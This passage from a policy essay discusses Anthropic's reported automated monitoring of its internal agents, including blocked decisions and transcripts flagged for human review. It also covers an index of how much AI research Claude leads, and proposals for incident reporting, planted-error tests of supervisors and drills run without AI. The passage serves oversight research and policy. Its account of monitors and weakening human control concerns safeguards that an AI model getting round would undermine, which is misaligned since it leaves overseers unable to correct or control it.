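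Anthropic has also published unusually detailed figures on its monitoring of its own agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and around 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to a person. This may be a sensible use of people's time, since nobody could read 100,000 transcripts a week, but it means that AI does most of the checking as well as most of the work being checked.

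### The share of AI research done by AI

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of this work in February and 26 per cent in August.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work measured was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

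Anthropic rated itself, drawing on internal records such as Slack messages and using its own models to decide which level each piece of work had reached. If newer models rate more generously, or staff began to describe their work differently, the index could rise without any change in who does the research. The company also has conflicting incentives, because a high number advertises Claude and a low one reassures regulators. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that other laboratories could produce the same index and have third parties validate it. The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is probably too large for rating errors alone to explain, but the exact figures deserve little trust until someone outside the company has checked a sample.

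The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the index measured working time, and Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising it takes time. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

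In a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the acceleration of AI research by AI the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 per cent of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is a long way off. A straight line through Anthropic's two figures reaches 50 per cent in about February 2027. An S-shaped curve, which the adoption of new technology often follows, reaches it by October 2026. Two points are too few to tell which curve is right, and RAND's "substantially automated" may not mean the same as "leads". But a government that checked the index once a year could learn of the crossing many months late.

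The index is relevant to gradual failures as well as sudden ones. Shulman hopes that people will use well-behaved AI to repair the damage done by AI. That depends on people still directing how AI develops, and a supervisor who approves work without understanding it directs very little. The index can't distinguish that supervisor from an attentive one, so companies should publish both the index and the number of planted errors their supervisors catch.

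### Which reports to collect

If failure is likely to be gradual, governments should put most of their effort into tracking what happens after release. They need incident reports with a low threshold for harm. These should also come from the hospitals, insurers, schools and public agencies that use AI, because a developer may never learn that someone was refused treatment because of its model. The public also needs a simple way to report. Current laws define incidents so narrowly that they would exclude almost all of these cases. A low threshold would produce too many reports to read individually, so most should be short and standardised, and officials should investigate only a random sample and any unusual clusters.

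Counts of reported harms need to be compared with how much AI is used. Companies that sell access to AI could report use by industry every quarter, and organisations that make important decisions about people could report how many they make with AI and how many a person reviews. Governments would have to look for harms that nobody reports, for example by surveying the same people every year, comparing refusals between insurers that use AI and insurers that don't, and testing whether staff can still do their work without AI. These measures are expensive and intrude on businesses that have done nothing wrong, so it makes sense to start with health care, public benefits, finance and electric power.

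Every leading developer should report the AI research index quarterly. Sarma and colleagues expect individual laboratories to be reluctant to develop or share such figures because of competition and how regulators might react. They suggest industry-wide voluntary commitments or agreements that governments help to arrange. Compute reports and dangerous-capability evaluations would play a smaller role, mainly helping to forecast what organisations will be able to delegate to AI.

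### A warning that obliges nobody

One objection is that slow trends are easy to ignore even when they are easy to see. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk with climate change, where each emission seems minor. The comparison is discouraging because emissions kept rising during the decades in which scientists measured greenhouse gases accurately. When a bad test score threatens a release, somebody has to decide what to do by a certain date, but nobody has to decide anything if human review falls by two percentage points a year, because each year looks much like the last. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump had dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules days before Anthropic published its index.

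Publishing an indicator achieves little by itself, but a law can specify in advance what an organisation must do when the indicator crosses a threshold. For example, if reviewers at a benefits agency caught fewer than 80 per cent of planted errors, the agency would have to return some of its cases to human officials until the reviewers improved. Permission to use AI for a critical function could also expire automatically after two years unless the organisation passed a drill without the AI. Nobody knows the right percentage, and Kasirzadeh leaves the critical threshold for society as a whole to later research. An agency can still choose a provisional figure for one function and correct it later, as long as it chooses the first figure before it depends on the system.

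Kulveit and colleagues would expect such rules to weaken over time. The more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. This is a good reason to begin with duties that cost little, such as planted errors and annual drills, and to have outsiders carry them out so that managers can't adjust the results. It is also a reason to pass the rules soon, because enforcing them requires officials who can still do the work themselves and recognize when a machine has done it badly.
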